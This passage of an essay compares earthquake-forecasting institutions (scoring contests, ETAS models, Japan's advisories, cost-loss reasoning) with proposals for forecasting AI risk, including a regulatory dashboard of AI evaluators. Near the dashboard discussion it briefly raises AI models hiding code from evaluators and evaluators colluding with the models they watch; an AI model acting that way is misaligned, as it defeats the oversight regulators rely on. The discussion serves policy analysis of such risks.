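The first two rows differ so much because earthquakes aren't independent. One large shock brings many others, so the count varies between periods far more than the Poisson formula allows. Schorlemmer and colleagues had noticed this in California's history. From 1932 to 2004, California averaged 15.45 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more per two and a half years, with a standard deviation of 10, where the Poisson formula implies about 4. They kept the formula for the first contest because the teams had written their forecasts for it.

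A scoring system still requires expert opinion, because somebody has to choose the rule. Here, that choice decided whether nearly all the models failed or nearly all passed. A forecast with more spread also passes more easily, because it agrees with a wider range of outcomes. Scoring has an advantage over a council because the experts' choices are public, and anyone who dislikes them can rerun the scores. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) released the forecasts for that purpose in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*.

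Scoring also revealed what looks like a plain mistake in one model, whose forecast files contained a long-term earthquake rate about 4,600 times the model's published rate. Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of its code. A council that had read only the published description would probably have missed the mistake.

The models were most useful after a large earthquake. From January 2009 to September 2010, a period that included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake near the Mexican border, the two best models gained about 5.85 over Helmstetter's map for each cell in which earthquakes occurred, which means they gave those cells roughly 350 times the probability that the map did. From July to October 2012, when the main activity was a swarm with no dominant shock, the best gain was 0.81, which was not statistically significant. Every model's forecast was too low on the days of the three largest shocks,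 because a model that learns from recent earthquakes can't forecast a large one unless smaller ones have come first.

Machine-learning models have made little difference so far. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) tested five neural networks on Californian data, and none did better than ETAS. The networks did best in quiet periods and worst during large sequences, partly because none of them accounted for the size of past earthquakes. Earlier work had claimed success for all five. One benchmark behind such claims divided Japanese earthquakes into month-long stretches and alternated them between training and testing, so a network could train on an earthquake's aftershocks and then be tested on forecasting the earthquake itself. The benchmark also excluded November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, a period that includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake.

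Independence is still a problem. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (November 2026) reported that the published code for another neural model, QuakeGPT, had used the test data to choose which version of the model to keep. A fair test needed a separate century of simulated earthquakes for that choice. In more careful comparisons, neural models performed about as well as ETAS. In *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026), one network trained once on southern California matched ETAS models tuned separately for each region, which would save a forecasting agency work. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) compared a network with ETAS models fitted to each map cell, and the model that passed its test of extreme counts was a version of ETAS with an extra parameter for spread.

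Good scores don't guarantee that officials will use them. Danijel Schorlemmer, who led the first report on the Californian contest, and the statistician Frederic Schoenberg call CSEP "a kind of gold standard" for statistical testing, but they write in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya* that it can be unclear whether anyone uses the results. California's official long-term forecast adopted Helmstetter's map as one option for background earthquakes. As far as Schoenberg and Schorlemmer know, CSEP has never influenced the fault-based part of any hazard model, which accounts for most of the danger.

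### Scoring yes-or-no questions

Most questions in AI forecasting tournaments have two possible answers, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by the end of the year. The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

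Suppose a tournament has ten questions and three of the events happen, all of them among the five that looked likeliest.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Well calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% on all ten questions | 0.21 | Yes |
| 60% on the five likeliest, 0% on the rest | 0.12 | Yes |
| 90% on the five likeliest, 0% on the rest | 0.165 | No |

Calibration alone would not distinguish the forecasters in the top two rows, although the second plainly knew more. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The third forecaster had the same knowledge as the second but scored worse by overstating it.

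The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if she reports 30%. If she reports 10% to look hard-headed, or 50% to look cautious, she expects 0.25. Many rules that sound fair don't have this property. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between probability and outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Forecasters would then do best by reporting 0% for any event they thought less likely than not.

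The logarithmic score, which corresponds to the seismologists' log-likelihood, is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two rules can give very different results for rare events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes a hypothetical world with a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year. The pandemic takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until it does, people who say about 0% have the better record. If it arrives in the fiftieth year, the person who said 2% every year has a total Brier penalty of 0.98, and the person who said 0% has 1.00. Under the logarithmic score, the first person's penalty is 4.9 and the second's is infinite. The logarithmic rule is clearly better for catastrophes, but it penalizes the 0% forecasts only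 after the catastrophe has happened.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Suppose Ana thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, and Ben thinks the chance is 10%. Both register their forecasts, and year after year no catastrophe happens. Ana gave each quiet year a probability of 0.99 and Ben gave it 0.90, so each one favours Ana by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. After n quiet years the evidence favours her by 1.1ⁿ to 1.

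| Quiet years | Chance of this if Ana is right | Chance of this if Ben is right | Odds in Ana's favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 32 | 72% | 3% | 21 to 1 |

Scientists often ask for odds of about 20 to 1 before they prefer one hypothesis to another, and Ana needs 32 years without a catastrophe to reach them. If Ben is right, there is a 97% chance that the catastrophe comes first. Smaller probabilities take far longer to tell apart. If Ana had said 0.1% and Ben 1%, it would take about 330 years to reach the same odds.

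A catastrophe wouldn't prove Ben right, either. If one happened in the fifth year, the evidence would favour him by about 7 to 1, but even if Ana's 1% a year is correct, there is more than a one in four chance of a catastrophe within 32 years. A government that must decide this year whether to act on Ben's forecast would learn almost nothing from his score on this question. A better scoring rule wouldn't help, because years without a catastrophe provide so little evidence.

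### Scoring the milestones instead

Supporters of public scoring reply that Ana and Ben probably disagree about more than the catastrophe. If Ben expects danger because he expects rapid progress, he should also expect particular milestones soon, such as a model completing a month-long software project. Forecasts of these milestones can be checked quickly, and a year of them can provide more evidence than 32 years of waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose the two register ten milestones for the next year, with Ben giving each an 80% chance and Ana 40%. Each milestone that AI reaches favours Ben by 2 to 1, and each one it misses favours Ana by 3 to 1. If AI reaches eight of them, the evidence favours Ben by 2⁸ / 3², or 28 to 1. If it reaches four, the evidence favours Ana by 46 to 1.

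This arithmetic assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, but AI outcomes usually aren't. One unusually good model could reach six milestones in a week, and the ten questions would then provide only as much information as perhaps three or four independent ones. To allow for this, AI forecasters would need something like the seismologists' wider distribution.

Writing the questions is also hard. *Hurdles of using forecasting* mentions at least five working definitions of human-level AI, and a forecaster could be right under one and wrong under another. It suggests bundles of overlapping questions that together approximate the vague idea, though these take more work and make tournaments duller. It also describes asking what some other group will forecast a year from now. Such questions resolve on time but test a forecaster's judgment of opinion as much as her judgment of AI. Under any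 of these methods, whoever chooses the questions has a good deal of power, but uses it before anyone knows which answers will help which side.

Milestones also distinguish only between forecasters who disagree about them. Ana and Ben might expect identical progress and disagree only about whether very capable AI would turn on its users. According to the same essay, some pessimists about AI hold views that nothing could refute before the disaster they predict, and have no near-term opinions strong enough to bet on. Public scoring can't help resolve a dispute like Ana and Ben's, so somebody would have to judge the arguments.

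The most serious objection is that skill at forecasting milestones may not carry over to the event that matters. Seismologists already face this problem. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer write that for the very largest earthquakes, most versions of the ETAS model seem "scarcely better" than a model with the same rate everywhere. Part of the trouble is that the log-likelihood score gives as much credit for forecasting a magnitude 3 earthquake as a magnitude 7, so a team can win on small ones. They suggest comparing the rate each model gave to the places and times of the largest 5% of earthquakes with its average rate. They also want more tests to cover the whole globe, because no single region has enough large earthquakes. Neither remedy is available for an event that can happen only once.

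The habits that win short tournaments could do harm on long-range questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives the example of "things will change more slowly than you think", a rule that works well over a few months but might fail badly over ten years. Evidence on long-range forecasting is thin and mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell toward chance at about five years. A 2023 study of 25-year forecasts about things that change slowly found an average Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if the events happened 8% of the time, always saying 8% would also have scored about 0.07. Seismologists would ask for a reference model before crediting the experts, and AI tournaments should do the same, for example by entering a simple extrapolation of each trend as a competitor.

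Near-term scores are therefore better at identifying bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. If a forecaster's reasoning implies that AI will pass certain milestones by 2027 and it passes none of them, the reasoning is wrong somewhere. If AI passes them all, the reasoning could still be wrong about the 2030s, because several incompatible accounts of that decade may have implied the same milestones. A forecaster can also escape the test by registering milestones that have little to do with the reasoning behind the headline date. Organisers could prevent that by asking for the milestones that the forecaster's own model produces, just as CSEP runs each forecasting program itself instead of asking its author for an opinion.

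## The case for an official forecasting service

A review council mostly waits for somebody to make a prediction, and the organisers of a scoring contest wait for the outcome. Neither tells people how likely an earthquake is this week. Supporters of an official forecasting service want a government agency to publish its own probabilities continuously, in quiet months as well as in crises, and update them as data arrive.

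One reason for an official service is that informal predictions and rumours spread when officials publish nothing, as the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found. An agency that publishes a number every day also doesn't have to decide when an emergency has begun before it speaks. If an agency speaks only in emergencies, people may take its silence for reassurance. A public number also makes it easier to judge outsiders' predictions, as it did for NEPEC at Vladimir Keilis-Borok's hearing in 1988.

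### From aftershocks to probabilities

Seismologists can update their probabilities because earthquakes cluster in regular ways. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, so about a tenth as many occur on the tenth day as on the first. Larger earthquakes produce more aftershocks, and aftershocks, like earthquakes in general, become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude.

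Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake produces, on average, two aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more on the first day. The other expected numbers follow.

| Day | Magnitude 4 or more | Magnitude 5 or more | Magnitude 6 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The last column gives the chance that an earthquake at least as large as the first will follow it. These chances add up to about 4.6% over the first five days. California's advisories have relied on a similar figure. In his history of the advisory plan for Cal OES, James Goltz cites a 1989 study by Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones, who estimated that 5% of the state's moderate earthquakes are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres.

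The ETAS model applies the same reasoning to every earthquake in the catalogue. Leaving out location, it gives the rate of earthquakes at time t as

rate(t) = μ + Σ K · 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all past earthquakes, each with magnitude Mᵢ and time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. Seismologists fit K, α, c and p to the region's history, and p usually comes out near 1, which reproduces the decline in the table. In full versions, each earthquake's influence also weakens with distance.

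The model does not physically distinguish between foreshocks, main shocks and aftershocks. Forecasters can therefore use one calculation to estimate both how many tremors will follow a disaster and the chance that a run of tremors will lead to a disaster. They have far more data for checking the first estimate than the second.

### Acting on a small number

In a town where the chance of a damaging earthquake in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000, one would happen about every 1,900 years. If a swarm begins nearby and the model gives a probability gain of 100, the chance for the coming week rises to 1 in 1,000. Officials could truthfully tell residents that the danger is 100 times greater than normal, or that there is a 99.9% chance that there won't be a damaging earthquake. Residents who heard only one of these statements would get the wrong idea.

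The commission found that real forecasts look like this. The probability of a large earthquake can change a great deal, but it usually stays below 1% a day. To decide what such a number justifies, economists use the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of a protective step, L the loss it would prevent if the earthquake came, and p the probability of the earthquake. Taking the step costs C whatever happens, and doing nothing costs pL on average. The step is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

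p > C / L

The sums in the next table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the step.

| Step, for one week | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Pays above a chance of | Worth it at 1 in 1,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A household moves its beds away from heavy shelves | $10 | $50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Yes |
| The fire service parks its engines outside a weak garage | $1,000 | $2 million | 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
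| The hospital postpones routine operations | $100,000 | $20 million | 1 in 200 | No |
| Everyone leaves town | $10 million | $500 million | 1 in 50 | No |

None of these steps would be worth the cost at the ordinary chance of 1 in 100,000. The swarm raises the probability enough to justify the two cheap ones, but the probability would have to rise another twentyfold to justify evacuation. An agency that could only order an evacuation or do nothing would have no use for the forecast.

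The rule assumes that officials can put a price on lives, that the step works, and that a false alarm does no harm beyond the cost C. The last assumption is doubtful if people start ignoring warnings after several false alarms. The commission found no formal method for deciding how to act on earthquake probabilities, and recommended that governments set thresholds in advance and support them with cost-benefit analysis.

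### The commission's plan, and practice in Italy and the United States

The commission surveyed China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. Several issued aftershock forecasts, but none regularly updated short-term forecasts for the whole country. The commission advised Italy to start with aftershocks, where the evidence was best, and then extend the same models to swarms and possible foreshocks. It also advised publishing official probabilities online continuously, even when they were low, so that people would learn which levels were normal.

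Before official use, a model would have to show reliability, which is close to calibration, and skill, which means doing better than a reference forecast. The commission illustrates the difference with a forecast that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy next year. The forecast is almost sure to come true, but anyone could predict as much from a map of past earthquakes. Testing would continue for as long as the model stayed in use.

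The commission wanted a review council as well as a forecasting service. This independent panel would report to the head of Italy's civil protection department, evaluate the models, interpret their output and judge outside predictions.

Italy's national geophysics institute had already started producing 24-hour aftershock forecasts, as a scientific test, on the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake of April 2009. The commission reports that these forecasts tracked the sequence with significant skill. By 2014, Warner Marzocchi and two colleagues at the institute had described the country's first official forecasting system, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014).

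An earlier American attempt went badly. In 2005 the USGS launched a website with daily maps of the chance of strong shaking across California, using a clustering model known as STEP. In *On Operational Earthquake Forecast and Prediction Problems*, Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza (2015) report that over 1,060 days the model implied about 850 map cells would experience shaking strong enough to cause slight damage, but only about 100 did. All five earthquakes responsible struck where the maps showed the lowest risk, about 1 in 10,000 or less. The site later closed because of coding problems. Five earthquakes are a small sample, and Kossobokov helped to develop a rival method with Keilis-Borok. Still, an official forecast that is about eight times too high would lead people to take many unjustified precautions. Critics could find the error because the agency had published numbers every day.

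California's advisories, which CEPEC drafts and Cal OES issues, are less regular. The 1990 plan's rule of thumb is to consider one when an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more strikes on a fault known to have produced large earthquakes. CEPEC has also acted on smaller earthquakes near the southern San Andreas Fault. During a swarm near the Salton Sea in 2009, it put the chance of a major earthquake at 1% to 5% over several days, and during the 2016 swarm it gave a range of 0.03% to 1% for a week. The 2016 range is wide, but how much that matters depends on the decision. By the figures in the table, a household should move its beds at either end of the range, while the hospital should postpone operations only near the top.

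Goltz told CEPEC in March 2026 that the plan was outdated and that foreshock probabilities remained extremely uncertain. He suggested that advisories, which have usually stressed the low probability of a larger earthquake, might also describe where one would cause shaking. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Planning Meeting* (2026) lists a talk on aftershock forecasting by Morgan Page of the USGS and a new subcommittee to help update the plan and its advisory statements. So even in California, official forecasting still depends partly on experts joining a call when something happens.

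### Japan's change from prediction to advisories

Japan has tried both predicting earthquakes and estimating their probability. In 1978 its parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Law for the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo. The last great earthquake there had struck in 1854, and historical records suggested that such earthquakes came every 117 years on average, give or take about 23, so the next one looked due. Scientists installed dense networks of instruments to detect its first signs. If a committee of experts judged that the earthquake was imminent, the prime minister would declare a warning, trains would stop, and schools and businesses would close.

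The Tokai earthquake still hasn't happened. In 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck a different part of the coast without official warning. In 2017 the government gave up the idea that scientists could reliably predict the Tokai earthquake, and the Japan Meteorological Agency began issuing information about the whole Nankai Trough, the undersea boundary that includes the Tokai section.

Under the new system, the Japan Meteorological Agency reports regularly on crustal activity around the Nankai Trough, even in quiet times. In *南海トラフ周辺の地殻活動* (2026), it announced on 7 August 2026 that it had seen no change that would make a great earthquake more likely than in normal times. It added a note that the chance over the next 30 years is high even in normal times, because about 80 years have passed since the last great earthquakes there. The note makes it harder to conclude from the announcement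 that there is no danger. The Tokai committee continued to meet after the policy it was created for ended. Agency records show that it held its 481st regular meeting in March 2026, jointly with the Nankai committee's 103rd meeting.

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, near the trough's western end. Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?* explains that it fell inside a zone the agency had defined in advance. The agency issued its first Nankai advisory, the second-highest level of alert. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata told reporters that the chance of a larger earthquake in the next week or so was about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. He also gave a 70% to 80% chance of a great earthquake in the trough within 30 years. At a constant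 rate, that is roughly 1 in 1,100 for any week, so even a chance of 1 in 300 would have been less than four times the usual weekly chance.

The advisory was disruptive for such a small gain. ARY News' *Japan warns of 'huge' earthquake after powerful tremor* reports panic-buying of rice and cancelled hotel bookings. The agency had asked people to check their preparations and be ready to leave quickly, but many went further. When the agency lifted the advisory after a week, no great earthquake had occurred.

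A second system has covered the northern Pacific coast since December 2022. When an earthquake there meets criteria set in advance, the agency announces that the chance of a much larger one in the next week has risen from about 0.1% to about 1%. It first used the system after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori at 11:15 p.m. on 8 December 2025, and issued the advisory at 2 a.m., according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026, it took a little over two and a half hours to issue an advisory for 182 municipalities, according to the same body's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* and *Earthquake Advisory*. In 2016, California's experts had needed until the next morning. The Japanese agency could act faster because it had settled the criteria, the probability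 and the wording beforehand.

KAFE's *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega quake* notes that no great earthquake followed the December advisory, and none followed the April one. Kota Iwamura, a Cabinet Office official, warned that a great earthquake could still occur after the April advisory was lifted, according to Adnkronos' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). These two outcomes are almost no evidence about whether the 1% figure is right, because if it is, about 99 advisories in 100 will end without a great earthquake. At the pace of the system's first three and a half years, the agency would need more than 150 years to issue 100 advisories, so seismologists can check the figure only by pooling earthquakes from around the world.

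### Should people prepare week by week?

Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada thinks that short-term warnings draw attention away from what saves lives. He writes that operational prediction has "mainly caused chaos at random times and finger-pointing after damaging earthquakes", apart from the successful Chinese evacuation of 1975, which he regards as luck. Wang (2013), in *Operational Earthquake Prediction*, wants seismologists to concentrate on stronger buildings, which would make prediction less necessary. In a 2014 article, he and Garry Rogers argued that preparedness "should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis" and that people can do little to protect themselves in a day.

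The example of the imaginary town supports part of this argument. Suppose that strengthening its school costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. The work is then worth the money if the chance of an earthquake during the building's life exceeds 2%. At 1 in 100,000 a week, the chance over a 50-year life is 2.6%, so strengthening the school is worthwhile whether or not there is ever a swarm. The week at 1 in 1,000 adds only a tenth of a percentage point. The case for the most valuable protection therefore depends almost entirely on the long-term rate, not the weekly forecast.

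But the easy precautions do depend on the weekly forecast. If the town has one such week every ten years, that week contains about 16% of the decade's risk. Residents who took precautions only then would get nearly a sixth of the benefit of taking them all the time, with one week of effort instead of 520. The other 84% of the risk would come in weeks when the forecast was normal, so a town that relied on forecasts instead of strong buildings would usually be caught unprepared.

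Kossobokov, Antonella Peresan and Giuliano Panza accept official warnings but object to small probabilities from models that have tested poorly. They prefer warnings that last months or years, which allow more kinds of preparation and let officials tighten or relax precautions in steps. Since 2005, researchers from this school have sent the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia a report every two months, with maps of the shaking to expect from possible earthquakes in areas where they have declared an increased probability. The three seismologists also argue that an alarm covering northern Honshu and Hokkaido from 2001 to 2011 could have led to measures that reduced the damage at the Fukushima nuclear plant. But they argue this in hindsight from one success, and a ten-year alarm for such a large, active area would need to be compared with the area's base rate of earthquakes.

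Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, and three colleagues from Italy, New Zealand and the United States replied to critics of short-term forecasting in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2014). They want agencies to publish short-term probabilities together with long-term ones, so that neither replaces the other. They argue that an alert can remind residents to fix their buildings, and that people are better than critics assume at recognising authoritative sources and making sensible decisions. In their view, "not communicating is hardly an option". They want each group of users to negotiate its own thresholds, since a hospital and a household have different costs.

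The reply is convincing on whether officials should publish what they know, because they can't keep an earthquake swarm secret and others will offer numbers if they don't. It is weaker on whether people use the numbers well. *The potential uses of operational earthquake forecasting* (Field, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes a workshop whose participants agreed that forecasts could be useful, but that is much easier to establish than whether forecasts reduce deaths. Japan's rice shortages suggest that some people respond to the word "megaquake" and not to the probability.

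Wang's objection is weaker against AI forecasts, which look years ahead. If the estimated probability of transformative AI within five years doubled, a government would have time for slow and expensive measures. But it would need an equivalent of the earthquake clustering models, and nobody has found patterns in AI progress as well established as those in earthquake sequences.

### A dashboard of AI risks

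Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or an outside contractor build a set of AI forecasters from the most capable models available. The forecasters would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific dangerous events, including a biological disaster and recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the companies carried on as planned. A dashboard would show how the probabilities changed.

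If the headline probability passed a threshold, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing the development of more advanced models. People would then audit the companies. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The economist Jason Abaluck contrasts this with rules that apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability in tests, which may be too late.

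He wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. His example meets most of the requirements that NEPEC set for earthquake predictions.

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 with general access before 1 June 2028, without stronger biosecurity safeguards |
| Event | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
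| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary or substantial cause |

The last requirement could be very hard to judge. Investigators would have to work out what the attackers could have done without the model.

Abaluck uses results from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, to argue that AI models might be able to produce the forecasts. He finds that the best language models of 2025 and 2026 forecast significantly better than those of 2024. They do about as well as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, though the human forecasts date from July 2024. He would therefore add less frequent forecasts by superforecasters until the models caught up. Models can already read far more internal material than a human panel and revise their forecasts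 constantly.

He proposes three kinds of validation before anyone relies on the dashboard:

- The evaluators should use their inside information to beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as when a company will release a model and how well it will score.
- They should forecast intermediate signs of danger correctly. One is how much an AI model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. Others are performance on laboratory problems in biology and success at persuading people to do costly things.
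- In both cases they should do better than superforecasters or prediction markets do on the same questions.

These tests could show that the evaluators forecast ordinary events well. As with the milestones that Ana and Ben bet on, success would not prove that the evaluators could estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If they reported that the probability had risen from 0.1% to 10%, there would be no record of past disasters to support either estimate.

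The trigger would also damage the evaluators' record. If they give a 10% chance that releasing a company's next model would cause disaster, and the regulator blocks the release, nobody can score the forecast because it was conditional on the release. If they give 0.1%, the release goes ahead and the forecast can be scored. After some years the dashboard would have many scored forecasts for releases the evaluators considered safe and none for releases the regulator blocked.

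Abaluck acknowledges that choosing the threshold is an unsolved problem. He is sure that regulators should act if the chance of extinction within a year exceeds 10%, and leaves lower thresholds for separate analysis. Under the cost-loss rule, that analysis would need the cost of acting, the loss from a disaster, and the chance that acting would prevent it. Suppose a three-month pause costs $200 billion, and a disaster killing a million people counts as a loss of $10 trillion, or $10 million a life. If the pause were certain to prevent the disaster, it would be worth its cost when the chance of disaster exceeded 2%. If the pause had only a one in four chance of preventing it, the threshold would be 8%. The dashboard would supply the probability of disaster but not the effect of the pause. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of what each policy would achieve matter more for decisions, but he expects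 them to depend heavily on the details of the policy.

He also suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. Three independent risks of 4% each would then appear as 4%, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11.5%. The highest figure is also sensitive to errors. If a dashboard tracked 60 forecasts and each had a 1% chance per week of wrongly crossing the threshold, there would be at least one false alarm in about 45% of weeks, assuming independent errors. Averaging several evaluators' estimates and waiting for a sustained rise would help, but would also delay the response.

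A pause is a drastic step, like evacuating a town, and it might be better to require milder steps at lower probabilities. At 0.5%, for example, a company might have to report to the regulator every week, and at 2% it might have to delay a release until outsiders had tested the model. Abaluck's proposal could include such a scale, and its penalties for concealment already escalate.

The system would also depend on the honesty of the companies and their models. A company that expected a pause could hide evidence, and Abaluck would deter this with audits, fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal charges. AI models might hide code from the evaluators, and he thinks regulators probably can't prevent this entirely. The evaluators might also collude with the models they were watching, so he would use evaluators from several sources and not tell the companies which ones.

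Secrecy would also make the forecasts hard to review. An evaluator built on one company's model would be reading its competitors' code, so Abaluck would run the evaluators in sealed environments that released probabilities to the public and explanations only to regulators. The public would see that a risk had risen from 1% to 6% without learning why. Outside experts could check the evaluators' record on ordinary events, but they couldn't examine the reasoning behind a forecast that stopped a company's work. When NEPEC questioned Keilis-Borok, it learned most from examining his reasoning, and an official AI forecasting service would need cleared experts to examine its evaluators' reasoning in the same way.

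## The case against an official panel

People who want a review council, a scoring contest or a forecasting service all think some forecasts deserve officials' attention. Opponents of an official panel doubt that the most alarming forecasts do, or expect an official body to handle even good forecasts badly. Most opponents still want governments to prepare for transformative AI without waiting for experts to agree on a date.

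### Forecasts too weak for a verdict

Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* that any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the rock over a large volume, which nobody can measure. If they are right, large earthquakes start the same way small ones do, with no special warning sign for instruments to detect.

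Scientists had reported thousands of earthquake warning signs, but generally only after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers asked for nominations of the best examples, it received 31. None fully met the group's criteria, yet the group put three on a preliminary list of significant precursors. A council of people who believe in a forecasting method might be just as lenient.

Geller and colleagues also doubted the most famous claimed success in earthquake prediction, the Chinese evacuation of 1975. Early reports described very few deaths, but an official Chinese publication of 1988 counted 1,328 dead and 16,980 injured. Residents had felt tremors for more than a day beforehand, so some may have left their homes without being ordered to.

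Max Wyss of the University of Alaska answered, in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, that at least some earthquakes are predictable, though not easily. He compared the sceptics to the experts who said that Columbus could not reach India by sailing west, but Columbus never did reach India. *Rethinking earthquake prediction* gives a better reply, that a large earthquake relieves the stress around its own fault, so that fault is not always close to breaking even if the Earth as a whole is. The paper also disputes the claim that only very accurate predictions are useful, since different people can take different precautions.

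In a 1999 debate on earthquake prediction hosted by the journal Nature, participants largely agreed that nobody could predict an individual earthquake precisely enough to plan an evacuation. They disagreed more about the value of probabilities. Geller and colleagues themselves recommended statistical estimates of shaking over 30 to 100 years for use in designing buildings. Their argument is therefore strong against predictions of individual earthquakes but much weaker against probabilistic forecasts.

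In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. Insurers can point to past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI would describe current technology, not the future systems people fear. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI forecasters have no comparable theory.

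A panel would have to rely on personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants had tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

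Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate the danger of a rare catastrophe a thousandfold. They calculate that if the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the fault from the forecasters' scores under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier score.

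These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and only the 1,000 or so on events with a chance below 1% would matter. Organisers could run a tournament of that size, but they couldn't find 1,000 rare events that resemble losing control of an AI system, so the deeper objection still holds.

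Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and an expert guess of 3% is a poor reason to make a company stop releasing its models. A panel's endorsement would give that number more authority without adding evidence.

But a government that ignores the number still has to decide. In the earlier example, an official who refuses a three-month pause certain to prevent the disaster is acting as if the disaster's chance were below 2%. One reader of the essay objected that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would do more harm than good. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. This is a reasonable rule for courts, but a government that applies it to a disaster with no precedent may get proof too late to prevent the disaster.

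A panel would not have to endorse a single number. Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers also use ways of expressing uncertainty that don't rely on probabilities. Even a range can help. If credible estimates run from 0.25% to 12%, a step worth taking at any probability above 0.1% is justified under all of them, while the case for a step worth taking only above 5% depends on which estimate the official believes. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments. Somebody has to check those explanations, and a review council could do that and tell a minister when a number has no basis.

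### Do committees understate danger?

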